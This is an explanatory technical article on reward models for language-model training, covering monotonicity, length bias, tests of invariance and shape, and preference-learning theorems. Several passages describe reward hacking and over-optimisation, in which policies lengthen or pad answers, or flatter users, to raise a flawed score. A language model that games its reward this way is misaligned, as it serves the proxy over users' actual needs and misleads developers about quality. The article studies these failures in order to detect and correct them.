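# Monotonicity and Length Bias in Reward Models

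## Reward models, response attributes and what "the right direction" means

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. People can compare two answers, though, and a model fitted to enough of these comparisons can score answers that no person has read. Ideally, the score is monotonic, meaning that it goes up, or at least not down, when a response gets better in one respect and stays the same in every other. Length bias, in which a response gains or loses reward merely for being longer, is the best-known case of a score changing for the wrong reason.

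### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on comparisons in which a judge sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes several kinds of judge: paid annotators, users of a chat product who click on the answer they like, and other language models, which cost far less than people. Some developers ask how strongly the judge prefers one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but they often reduce the answer to one "chosen" and one "rejected" response. The chosen response need not be correct, because the judge only has to think it looks better than the other one.

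To turn choices into a score, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(y) for the score of response y to some prompt, and r(z) for the score of a rival response z. The model puts the probability that a judge prefers y to z at

P(y preferred to z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 between the scores gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Because the probability depends only on the gap, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A reward of 4 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses.

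In the usual design, as Lambert describes it, the developer takes an existing language model and adds a small linear layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number. Training then adjusts the model to make the quantity

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

as small as possible on average over the comparisons. This loss is large when the rejected response has the higher score and shrinks towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. The formula contains no term for accuracy, helpfulness or any other reason a judge might have had. Any feature of the text that helps to tell chosen from rejected responses will lower the loss, whether or not it had anything to do with the choice, and most of the trouble with reward models starts there.

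### Where the score goes

The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert sets it out in three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to preference data, then optimise the language model against the reward model's score. In the last step the language model goes by the name of policy. It writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, give the quantity that training maximises as

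r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy assigns to the response, π₀(y) is the probability it assigned before reinforcement learning began, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. Rejection sampling makes the same selection and then trains the policy on the selected responses, so the reward model filters the training data. Lambert puts the usual number of responses per prompt for rejection sampling at 10 to 30 or more. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, also list automated red-teaming, the machine search for prompts that make a model misbehave, as a use of reward models.

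All of these procedures favour high scores, so errors in the score are more serious than they look on average. Even if a reward model only occasionally overrates one kind of response, best-of-N will still pick out those cases. Lambert calls the general problem over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising during training while response quality peaks and then declines.

### Attributes, and why length is the standard case

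An attribute is a property of a response that one can name and vary, such as accuracy, helpfulness, length or tone. Some attributes should affect the reward, but a spurious attribute should not when everything that matters to quality is the same. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers several spurious attributes that a computer can count, including characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that produce bold type. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists others that are harder to measure, namely agreement with the user's opinions, overconfidence, the position of an answer, resemblance to the style of particular language models, and invented supporting details.

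Length bias is an increase or decrease in reward caused by length alone, with quality held constant. Higher average scores for long responses don't establish length bias, since those responses may be better. Fein and colleagues explicitly aim for a score that length does not affect among equally correct answers, rather than one that ignores length across all responses.

Length bias can run in either direction. The usual complaint is that reward models favour long responses regardless of how helpful they are. Fein and colleagues found this in an older reward model, but several newer ones gave lower scores to wordy correct answers. The researchers attribute this overcorrection to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise reports that its comparison models gave lower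 rewards to longer answers in mathematics. A measure of length bias therefore needs a sign. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies models that judge answers about images, subtracts the judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is better from its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better. The result is positive if the judge favours longer answers and negative if it favours shorter ones.

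Length has drawn so much of the attention paid to spurious attributes partly because it is easy to measure. A program can count characters or words, whereas checking accuracy requires a reference answer or a competent reader.

Length also correlates with quality, which makes it hard to separate from the things a reward model should learn. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) had a model answer the same questions under an instruction to be comprehensive, an instruction to be brief, or no instruction about detail. The comprehensive answers won most often and the brief ones least. The paper attributes this to the amount of information in the answers, and more information takes more words. Lambert adds that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to someone who judges them quickly. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that longer responses are overrepresented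 among the chosen ones. A reward model that has learned only "longer is better" will thus get many comparisons right. Shen and colleagues treat length as a confounding factor because it varies with the qualities people care about and the model can use it as a shortcut.

A policy can lengthen a response more easily than it can make it more accurate. Accuracy takes knowledge or reasoning that the policy may not have, while length takes only more text, such as a restatement of the question, another caveat or a summary at the end. The incentive to write more does not depend on human taste. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which responses also grew longer when the policy was trained on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a response must meet. In that study, 90.2% of the weight lay on criteria that require something to be present, and longer responses to the same prompt met more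 of them. Criteria that require something to be absent showed no such link with length.

### Monotonicity and the other shapes

The formal definition of monotonicity comes from outside language modelling. Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, were concerned with models that score people, for example for a scholarship or a credit rating. They write such a model as f(x, z), where z is the input of interest (an amount now, not a rival response) and x stands for all the other inputs. The model is monotonic in z if

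f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z) for every x, every z and every δ > 0.

The word "every" makes this a demanding condition. A model whose output rises with z on average can still violate it for some inputs where training data were sparse. Wang and Gupta trained a neural network to predict from grades and an entrance test whether law students would pass the bar exam, and at one test score it rated students with a grade average of 2.7 above students with 3.5. Its accuracy on fresh data was 94.89%, against 94.97% for a model they had constrained to be monotonic, so the fault could not be detected from accuracy alone. But because the definition uses ≥ rather than >, a model that ignores z altogether satisfies it.

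The definition also requires all other inputs to stay fixed. This is easy in a table of law students, where one can raise a student's grade and leave the test score alone. A response's length can't be changed on its own, because any added words may also inform, repeat or contradict what comes before them. For a reward model, the definition therefore has to apply to a counterfactual pair, which is two responses meant to differ in only one attribute. The more the two responses differ in other attributes, the less a test can establish.

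Some attributes, such as confidence, have no single right direction. Fein and colleagues hold that an ideal reward model should favour a more confident statement if the answer is correct and a less confident one if it is wrong, so the reward should rise with confidence for some values of x and fall for others. Even where the other inputs settle the direction, a rising curve is only one of the shapes that reward might properly take when plotted against an attribute.

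Reward should rise with accuracy, because correcting an error should never lower it. It should stay flat as padding, meaning words that add nothing, increases. (This is a choice of norm. A reader in a hurry could fairly say that padding makes an answer worse and should lower the reward a little, but then the reader's time has become part of quality, and length is no longer spurious.) Useful detail should bring diminishing returns, with reward levelling off, because the first worked example in an explanation may help a great deal and the fifth hardly at all. If the user wants a certain length, such as a summary of about 200 words, reward should peak there and fall on both sides. *Global Optimization Networks* (Zhao, Louidor and colleagues, 2022) calls a function with this last shape unimodal, meaning that it has a maximum and never rises as one moves away from it. The paper counts both unimodality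 and diminishing returns as shape constraints, which are restrictions a designer can build into a model so that its output responds to an input only in a chosen way.

With r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the rewards at three evenly spaced levels of an attribute, from low to high, the forms look like this:

| Expected form | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Accuracy | r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ r₃ |
| Flat | Padding | r₁ = r₂ = r₃ |
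| Levelling off | Useful detail | r₂ − r₁ ≥ r₃ − r₂ ≥ 0 |
| Peaked | Length, with the requested size at the middle level | r₁ ≤ r₂ ≥ r₃ |

### Checking direction, invariance and shape

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool adapted from software engineering that has strongly influenced how people test language software for such relations. CheckList tests a model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs. One of its three test types, the minimum functionality test, is a set of simple examples with known answers. The other two compare a model's outputs before and after a change to the input.

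An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output. Ribeiro and colleagues swapped place names in tweets to airlines, which should not change the sentiment, and Google's commercial sentiment model failed on 20.8% of the cases. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the output in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make it more positive, yet with additions of this kind the same model's score rose by more than 0.1, which counted as a failure, in 34.6% of cases. Neither test requires knowing the correct sentiment of the original tweet, because both compare two outputs. They therefore suit reward models well, since no response has a known true reward.

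For a reward model, the directional test becomes a monotonicity test, which checks that the reward does not fall when a desirable attribute increases and the rest stays the same. The invariance test works as before, but changes a spurious attribute instead of the place name. In both tests, the tester has to decide how large a change in reward counts, because two scores will almost never be identical. Reward has no natural unit, but the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough scale by converting a gap in reward into a predicted preference. A gap of 0.1 shifts that preference from 50% to 52.5%, which few people would worry about, while a gap of 1 shifts it to 73%.

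Tests of this kind compare only two levels of an attribute, so they can show the direction of a change in reward but not the shape of the curve. NIST's *Response surface designs*, a page of its handbook for engineers, gives the general rule that two settings of a factor are enough to describe a straight line, while a simple curve needs at least three and a curve that bends twice needs four. For example, if a reward model gives equal scores to versions of an answer at 100 and 300 words, it passes an invariance test on that pair, even though its score at 200 words might be far higher or far lower. A rise between 100 and 200 words is also ambiguous, because the score could then keep rising, level off or fall. The same limit applies to the models that Zhao and colleagues build, whose peaked functions need at least three points along each input. A shape test therefore measures reward at three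 or more levels and compares the whole curve with the expected form. The placement of those levels also matters, because three points before a peak would still look like a steady rise.

A good result on one attribute does not guarantee a good result on another. For example, a reward model might add a fixed bonus for accuracy and a small bonus for every word. Its score rises with accuracy at any given length, so it passes a monotonicity test on accuracy without a single failure, but it still scores a wrong answer above a right one if the wrong answer has enough padding. This leaves open which test would reveal the preference for padding, and whether that test can change the padding and nothing else.

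## What monotonicity guarantees in theory, and what it does not

A short formula puts numbers on the case of a reward model that passes its monotonicity test but also pays for length. Suppose that a single number h, the helpfulness of a response, captures everything about its quality. Let L be its length in words, and let the reward be

r = h + 0.8·log₂(L/100).

The reward is h plus a length term, which is zero at 100 words and grows by 0.8 each time the length doubles. If a tester raises h and keeps the length L fixed, the reward rises by the same amount at any length, so the test always passes. Yet a response with h = 2.5 and 400 words scores 2.5 + 1.6 = 4.1, while one with h = 3 and 100 words scores 3.0. With that gap of 1.1, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts a 75% preference for the worse response. That response would need only about 155 words to make up the half-point difference in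 h.

The test misses this because it compares r(h + δ, L) with r(h, L). The length term is the same on both sides and cancels, as any other function of length would. If the sign is reversed, so that r = h − 0.8·log₂(L/100), the helpfulness test gives the same flawless result, but a response with h = 3.5 and 400 words scores 1.9 and loses to one with h = 3 and 100 words, which still scores 3.0. Someone who saw only the helpfulness results couldn't tell a model that rewards length from one that overcorrects and penalises it. Using a network built to be monotone in helpfulness wouldn't help either, because that constraint doesn't restrict the length term.

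Monotonicity in the good attributes therefore doesn't limit the influence of spurious ones. Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning compare responses that differ in both helpfulness and length, so the length term doesn't cancel. Detecting it requires an invariance test on length, in which doubling the length while holding h fixed moves the reward up or down by 0.8. This test doesn't cover bold type, exclamation marks or flattery, each of which needs its own test.

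### How a test can pass falsely

All of this assumes that the tester can raise h without changing L. Suppose instead that every "more helpful" version is also twice as long, and that the reward is the length term alone, r = 0.8·log₂(L/100). The reward then rises by 0.8 on every pair, which gives a predicted preference of 69% for the "more helpful" version. Every pair passes the test even though helpfulness has no effect on the reward. A larger sample would make the wrong conclusion look more certain, because every pair has the same flaw.

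The table shows how four rewards change under three edits to a response. "More helpful" means that h rises by 0.5.

| Reward | More helpful, same length | More helpful, twice as long | Equally helpful, twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| h + 0.8·log₂(L/100) | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| h − 0.8·log₂(L/100) | +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| 0.8·log₂(L/100) | 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

When the more helpful version is also twice as long, the length-only reward passes the monotonicity test, but the reward that penalises length fails despite responding correctly to helpfulness. A test that lets length vary can therefore produce both false passes and false failures. Even when the lengths are equal, the length-only reward passes because the formal definition allows a change of zero, so in practice the test has to require a minimum increase in reward.

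Invariance tests can fail in the same way. Suppose doubling an answer's length buries its main point and lowers its helpfulness, h, by 0.8. The reward h + 0.8·log₂(L/100) then gives both versions the same score, so the test detects no length bias even though the reward adds 0.8 for each doubling of length.

Statistics may help correct a confounded test afterwards. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model judges another model's answers against a baseline's on 805 instructions. To estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long, it fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then sets the length term to zero. Before the correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from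 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After the correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%.

The correction requires data with both long and short responses for each thing under comparison, a condition statisticians call positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that if a model's responses are always longer than the baseline's, nobody can accurately estimate their quality at equal length. If the more helpful version in every pair is twice as long, the condition fails completely, and a regression can divide the credit between helpfulness and length only by assumption. The tester then has to create the missing cases, which is the purpose of rewriting experiments.

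### When useful detail takes words

A serious objection to holding length fixed is that making an answer more helpful usually means adding something, such as a worked example, a warning or a missing step. If the improved version must stay at 100 words, the writer has to cut something else or compress the whole answer. The test then measures how well a response uses its space, and a reward model could do well on it while scoring thorough answers too low.

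The evidence partly supports the objection. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* traces the preference for longer answers to the information in them. It separates this "information mass" from desirability, which covers correctness, consistency and other qualities that do not depend on length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length bias, leaves open whether length and human preference should be uncorrelated, since people often like detail and sometimes ask for it.

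Corrections that treat all length as suspect can also reduce accuracy. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions. An ordinary reward model agreed with the human choice on 62.2% of pairs, while two versions corrected for length agreed on 59.1% and 57.9%. On pairs classed as length-sensitive, the failure rate rose from 19% to about 45%. But the researchers classed the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, so any model that stopped favouring long responses was bound to do worse on that subset. This sorting also can't show whether people wanted more words or the content those words added. The smaller drop in overall accuracy is better evidence of the harm from correction.

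Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, a variable through which a cause acts on an outcome. Their correction aims to isolate the direct effect of a model's quality on the judge's choice, excluding any effect that passes through length. But if extra information reaches the judge only through extra words, the correction also removes some of the quality. On AlpacaEval, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that most of what it removed was not quality, although the comparison covers only 38 models and the difference falls just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

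A tester can avoid the problem by treating padding, rather than length itself, as the spurious attribute. The tester lets the improved answer grow to 200 words, so that it has room for its detail, and pads the original to 200 words with material that adds nothing. In the table, this comparison is the second-to-last column minus the last. The result is 0.5 for each of the three rewards that respond to helpfulness and 0 for the length-only reward, and all four are correct.

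The method needs neutral padding, which is hard to write. When *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* pasted GPT-4's answers three times over, a GPT-4 judge preferred the originals, and answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. The paper attributes both results to lower desirability, which it says repetition causes by damaging consistency. Padding that makes a text worse would give the improved version an unfair advantage in the comparison, so the tester should also check how much padding alone changes the reward and whether readers mind it.

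### Why passing every test would still leave errors

A reward model that rises with every good attribute and ignores every spurious one can still rank responses wrongly, because neither property determines how much weight each good attribute gets relative to the others. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true values of cleaning these rooms are 1, 1.5 and 3, but the robot receives a reward of 1 for each. The reward rises with every room cleaned and includes nothing spurious, but it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2) above cleaning only the kitchen (1), even though their true values are 2.5 and 3. A reward model that gives equal weight to accuracy and a friendly tone could make the same kind of mistake.

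Skalse and colleagues define a standard that would rule such mistakes out. A stand-in reward is unhackable if no switch from one policy to another can raise it while lowering the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose at random, the only stand-ins that meet the standard are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does and those that are constant, which are useless. Policies that randomise can mix outcomes in any proportion, so any difference in relative weights will change how some pair of policies is ranked. The standard is deliberately strict, in that a single bad pair violates it even if training would never find that pair. Useful unhackable rewards exist for any finite set of policies. Monotonicity in one attribute guarantees much less than unhackability does.

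Attributes that a reward leaves out are at particular risk. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) considers a system that optimises a continuous reward which strictly rises with some of the attributes people care about and omits the others. It proves that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because the system can raise the reward further as long as it can still reduce any of them. For example, suppose a 200-word summary earns reward for each fact it contains and nothing for readability. This reward would pass a monotonicity test on facts, but it gives the policy a reason to keep cutting connecting words until only a list of facts remains.

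### What one more comparison does to the score

A reward model's relative weights depend on its training comparisons and on how the learning rule uses them. If a judge adds the comparison "y is better than z", one would expect the retrained model to favour y over z at least as much as before. A learning rule satisfies preference monotonicity if adding such a comparison never reduces y's learned score minus z's. The monotonicity in the preceding examples is a property of the finished score, and neither property implies the other.

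Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, studied it for a broad family of rules that minimise a loss of the form

Loss(θ) = R(θ) + Σ ℓ(s_y(θ) − s_z(θ), c).

In this formula, θ is the model's parameters, s_y(θ) is the score it gives response y, and c is the judgement, which is +1 if the judge preferred y and −1 if the judge preferred z. R is an optional penalty on the parameters, and the sum runs over all comparisons. Setting ℓ = −log σ(c·(s_y − s_z)) gives the usual loss for reward models. The family also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the score of a response is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)), up to a term shared by all responses to the prompt, so the policy's probabilities act as the reward.

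Bareilles and colleagues distinguish several quantities that might rise when response y beats response z. Pairwise monotonicity requires the gap between their scores, s_y − s_z, to widen, while individual-score monotonicity requires s_y to rise and s_z to fall. If training on this win moves s_y from 2.0 to 1.5 and s_z from 1.0 to 0.2, the gap widens from 1.0 to 1.3, so only the pairwise property holds. The fall in s_y matters if another response overtakes y, as a third response whose score stays at 1.8 would.

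The main theorem guarantees the pairwise property locally, meaning for a new comparison of very small weight ε. The starting parameters θ* must minimise the existing loss, with zero gradient and a loss that curves upwards in every direction (the Hessian matrix H is positive definite). The scores and the loss must be smooth, and some change in the parameters must be able to change the gap. A full-strength preference for y must also favour a wider gap, however wide it already is.

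The argument takes a few lines. Let g be the gradient of the gap s_y − s_z, the direction in parameter space that widens it fastest. At θ* all the existing forces on the parameters balance. The new comparison adds a push of size εα along g, where α is positive because the comparison favours a wider gap. The old loss resists movement in proportion to its curvature, so the minimum shifts by about εα·H⁻¹g. The gap therefore changes by about

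εα·gᵀH⁻¹g,

and since H is positive definite, this quantity is positive whenever g is not zero. For the Bradley-Terry loss, α equals 1 − σ(s_y − s_z), the probability that the model had given to the opposite judgement. A comparison that surprises the model pushes harder than one it had already predicted.

Some published losses do not meet the conditions. The SLiC loss has a kink, so it isn't smooth enough for the proof. IPO uses (1 − gap)², which is smallest when the gap is 1. If the gap is already 3, another vote for y reduces it.

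The guarantee for a newly added vote holds for full-strength preferences, but not for every graded judgement that favours y. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) extended this line of work in *The Benefits of Diversity* to models that learn from both comparisons and ratings. They proved that adding a graded comparison widens the gap between y and z if the preference for y is stronger than the model predicted, and narrows it if the preference is weaker. For example, on a scale from −1 to 1, if the model predicted a preference of 0.8 for y, adding a judgement of 0.3 brings y closer to z.

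It is debatable how much the local theorem covers in practice. Bareilles and colleagues argue that an infinitesimal weight is close to realistic, since one comparison among very many has little effect. The assumption about the minimum seems harder to defend, because large networks commonly have directions in parameter space along which the loss hardly changes, and developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. A stronger result holds when the loss is convex and the penalty strongly convex, which is typical if the score is a linear function of fixed features. In that case, adding any number of full-strength votes for y, each at full weight, never narrows the gap. This result covers a reward model that keeps its language model frozen and trains only the final linear layer, with a penalty on large weights, but not one that also trains the language model.

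### Why the chosen response can lose

Bareilles and colleagues also measured how scores change during training. They ran DPO on six Llama models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of three sizes from 1 to 8 billion parameters, using comparisons from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset built from AI feedback. They recorded the scores of the chosen and rejected responses before and after each update. Each score sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Base models tended to behave better than instruction-tuned ones, but the researchers call this pattern far from robust. The experiment shows that the chosen response's score can fall in ordinary training, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. It also covers only policies trained with DPO, not separate reward models.

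These falls do not contradict the theorem, which covers the gap alone. Write g_y and g_z for the gradients of the two scores. After one very small training step on the comparison, the gap has grown in proportion to the squared length of g_y − g_z, which can't be negative. The change in the chosen response's own score is proportional to

‖g_y‖² − g_y·g_z.

The update lowers the chosen response's score if the rejected response's score depends on the same parameters and responds to them more strongly. The rejected response's score then falls even more. Bareilles and colleagues found a condition that would guarantee the individual property for trained models. It requires that, in a matrix with a row and a column for every possible response to a prompt, each diagonal entry be at least as large as everything else in its row. Since the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their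 length, they consider it highly unlikely that any rule for training language models on comparisons satisfies this condition.

In the DPO literature, a fall in the chosen response's probability is called likelihood displacement. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) stresses that a growing margin between the two responses does not necessarily mean that their probabilities are changing in the right way. It lists several remedies, including DPO-Positive, a variant that stops the chosen response's probability from falling. Such variants add terms for a single response to the loss, so they fall outside the family that Bareilles and colleagues analysed. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still considers the problem critical. It cites work that links likelihood displacement to pairs whose responses the model represents similarly, and reports that filtering out such pairs can work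 better than adding a term that rewards imitation of good responses.

That link matters for counterfactual pairs, which are similar by design. If y and z differ only in padding, g_y and g_z are nearly the same, so the expression above is a small difference between two large numbers, and that difference could be positive or negative. It seems that a developer who trains on counterfactual pairs to remove length bias can count on the gap between the two versions moving in the right direction, at least for a small step on that pair, but can't count on the better version gaining relative to other responses. The published evidence for this problem comes from policies, and a reward model with its own scoring layer may be less prone to it.

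### Learning rules that generalise

These reversals can occur even in a linear model, as *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows with a two-feature example. Response a has features (1, 0), b has (2, 0) and c has (0, 1), and the score is β₁ times the first feature plus β₂ times the second. A judge prefers a to b. The model can narrow b's lead over a only by lowering β₁, which also lowers a's score. If β starts at (1, 0.5), the scores of a, b and c are 1, 2 and 0.5. If training lowers β₁ to 0.4, they become 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5, so a now ranks below c, although nobody compared the two.

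Fageot and colleagues treat this as a bug, because a user who praised a sees it downgraded and may start to report preferences tactically. It is less clearly a bug if the first feature is length beyond some minimum. In that case, the judge has chosen the shorter of two responses, the model's weight on length has dropped, and a has fallen relative to c, which is shorter still. Many people would call that sensible generalisation. Individual-score monotonicity is reasonable to want in a system that ranks items on people's behalf, but a reward model that violates it isn't necessarily generalising badly.

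The simplest way to guarantee the stronger property is to give every response its own score parameter, as the original Bradley-Terry model does. But that model can't generalise to responses nobody has compared, which all get a score of zero. Fageot and colleagues wanted a model that generalises and keeps the guarantee. Theirs scores an item with a linear function of its features, and can include a penalty that pulls the scores of similar items together. They prove that if the features satisfy a condition they call a diffusion embedding, full-strength votes for an item never lower its score. In their analogy, a comparison pumps heat from the loser to the winner, and the heat then spreads to similar items without ever leaving the winner colder than it was before the comparison.

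One way to meet the condition is to sort items into separate classes and make each item's score the sum of a class score, shared by all members, and a residual of its own. In the researchers' example, videos are sorted by channel, and a vote for one video also raises the scores of the others on its channel. In tests on synthetic data, a model given the classes needed far fewer comparisons to reach a given accuracy than one that learned each score separately.

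The guarantee is fragile. When Fageot and colleagues drew features at random for 2 to 15 items, monotonicity became much less likely as the items came to outnumber the features. Language models are an extreme case, since the responses they might have to score vastly outnumber any set of features. Overlapping classifications can also break the guarantee. The paper gives an example with five items in which combining two classifications breaks monotonicity, even though each preserves it alone. Responses also fall into overlapping classes, for example by length and by tone.

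### How a monotone rule learns a length preference

The class-plus-residual model also lets us calculate how a monotone learning rule responds to biased comparisons. In this example, the classes are long and short responses instead of channels, and the model learns from 50 comparisons, each between a new long response and a new short one. Every class score and residual has the same normal prior (mean 0, variance 1), which pulls it mildly towards zero, and the loss is Bradley-Terry. By the theorem of Fageot and colleagues, this learning rule is monotone in the strong sense.

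Suppose first that the judges choose the long response every time. Each comparison affects the residuals of its two responses and both class scores. Since each residual is affected by one comparison and each class score by all 50, the "long" class score at the minimum is 50 times as large as a long response's residual. Nearly everything the model has learned is about length. For a long and a short response it has never seen, the score gap is 3.3, which gives a predicted preference of 96% for the long one. If the judges choose the long response in only 30 of the 50 comparisons, the predicted preference for unseen responses is 60%, the same as the judges' rate.

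The rule agrees with every comparison, so it reproduces any preference for length they contain. Preference monotonicity does not prevent this because, like the training loss, it does not depend on the judges' reasons. If they picked the long responses for their correct facts, a model whose only input is the class will still assign higher rewards to long responses. Adding accuracy as a feature would help only if the data included some long inaccurate responses and some short accurate ones, which is the positivity condition again.

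In real preference data, the chosen responses tend to be longer, and *Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence that they also tend to validate the user more, so the same reasoning applies to flattery. The calculation is idealised, since a neural reward model has no explicit "long" class and must infer length from its internal features.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a length preference can be traced to individual judgements. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), researchers flipped labels in a training set to create length-biased judgements, then trained a reward model built on Llama-3-8B. They searched for the flipped comparisons with influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributes to a model's behaviour on a chosen set of test cases. This method found them more reliably than any of the baselines, but it needs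 test cases built for each bias, so the researchers had to know which bias they were looking for.

The same mechanism can help a developer reduce length bias. In the simple model, each comparison in which a short, accurate response is preferred to a long, padded one lowers the "long" class score, which reduces the advantage of every other long response. For a neural reward model, the local theorem guarantees only that a small amount of such data will not widen the padded response's lead over the accurate one in that pair. Whether the correction extends to other prompts, or overshoots and penalises length, depends on how the model generalises.

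## Correlations between reward, length and quality

The simplest way to look for length bias is to score existing responses and plot their rewards against their lengths. Shen and colleagues did this in 2023 with 4,000 outputs from a language model that had been trained to follow instructions but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Their reward model, trained on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, clearly gave higher scores to longer outputs. To reduce this bias, they trained the main reward model together with a much smaller one, adding random noise to the small model's inputs so that it would learn little besides length. They then kept only the main model, whose rewards varied less with length.

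The plot alone doesn't show that the original model rewarded length itself. The longer outputs may have been better, or they may have answered prompts whose outputs tend to get higher rewards.

### Pooling over different prompts

Two prompts illustrate the second possibility. One asks for the capital of Peru, and the other asks how to train for a marathon. Each has four responses, two of one length and two of another.

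| Prompt | Length in words | Rewards of the two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of Peru | 50 | 0 and 2 |
| Capital of Peru | 150 | 0 and 2 |
| Marathon training | 350 | 2 and 4 |
| Marathon training | 450 | 2 and 4 |

For either prompt alone, the correlation between length and reward is zero, because the longer responses get the same two rewards as the shorter ones. Over all eight responses it is 0.67, but only because the marathon responses are on average 300 words longer and score 2 points higher than the responses to the other prompt.

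A difference in reward between responses to different prompts has little practical meaning. Best-of-N chooses only among responses to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss also compares only those responses, so it doesn't fix the level of one prompt's rewards relative to another's. The within-prompt correlation, computed separately for each prompt and then averaged, is more useful.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, calculated the correlation between length and reward within sets of eight responses to the same prompt. The average correlation was 0.72 for a reward model trained on WebGPT's question-answering data, 0.55 for one trained on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and 0.67 for one trained on conversations with machine-generated preferences. Because each correlation was calculated within a single prompt, the link between length and reward in these early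 reward models was not an artefact of pooling responses to different prompts.

Later results are harder to interpret when only the pooled correlation is available. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, reports a pooled correlation of 0.31 between reward and length over 5,000 prompts with five responses each. The longest response received the highest reward for only 30.8% of the prompts, and the paper concludes that length was not the main influence on the reward. That seems fair, but 30.8% is still about one and a half times the 20% expected if length were irrelevant.

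Pooling different kinds of prompts can also hide a correlation with length. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) examined 1,200 responses that judges had rated for sycophancy, meaning flattery and undue agreement. The correlation between length and sycophancy was 0.178 overall, but 0.548 among prompts in which the user applied pressure by claiming authority. It was −0.163 among prompts that invited the model to validate the user's ego, because the most sycophantic responses to these were short and effusive. These are sycophancy ratings rather than rewards, but pooling can also hide length bias in a reward model that favours long answers to one kind of prompt and short answers to another.

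### Estimating several attributes at once

Responses to the same prompt differ in many ways besides length, and a regression can estimate how much each difference contributes to the reward. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied one to the 160,800 pairs of responses in Anthropic's dataset. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every response for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features that the data were meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, that a reward model might pick up by accident. The regression has the form

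reward = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + error,

where x₁ is 1 if the response has the first feature and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the others. The coefficient β₁ estimates how many points the first feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same. The term α takes a separate value for each prompt, which absorbs any difference in level between prompts and so avoids the pooling problem.

Revel and colleagues compared two versions of a small open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Both were trained on other comparison data, but only the later version was also trained on Anthropic's. The coefficient for harmlessness was −0.85 in the earlier version and 2.09 in the later one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this raises the predicted probability of preferring the harmless response from 30% to 89% when two responses differ only in harmlessness. The coefficient for eloquence fell from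 1.40 to 0.81, which lowers the corresponding probability for the eloquent response from 80% to 69%. The later version also rewarded helpfulness, positive sentiment and refusals, and it penalised breaches of privacy, sexually explicit content and claims to have human traits.

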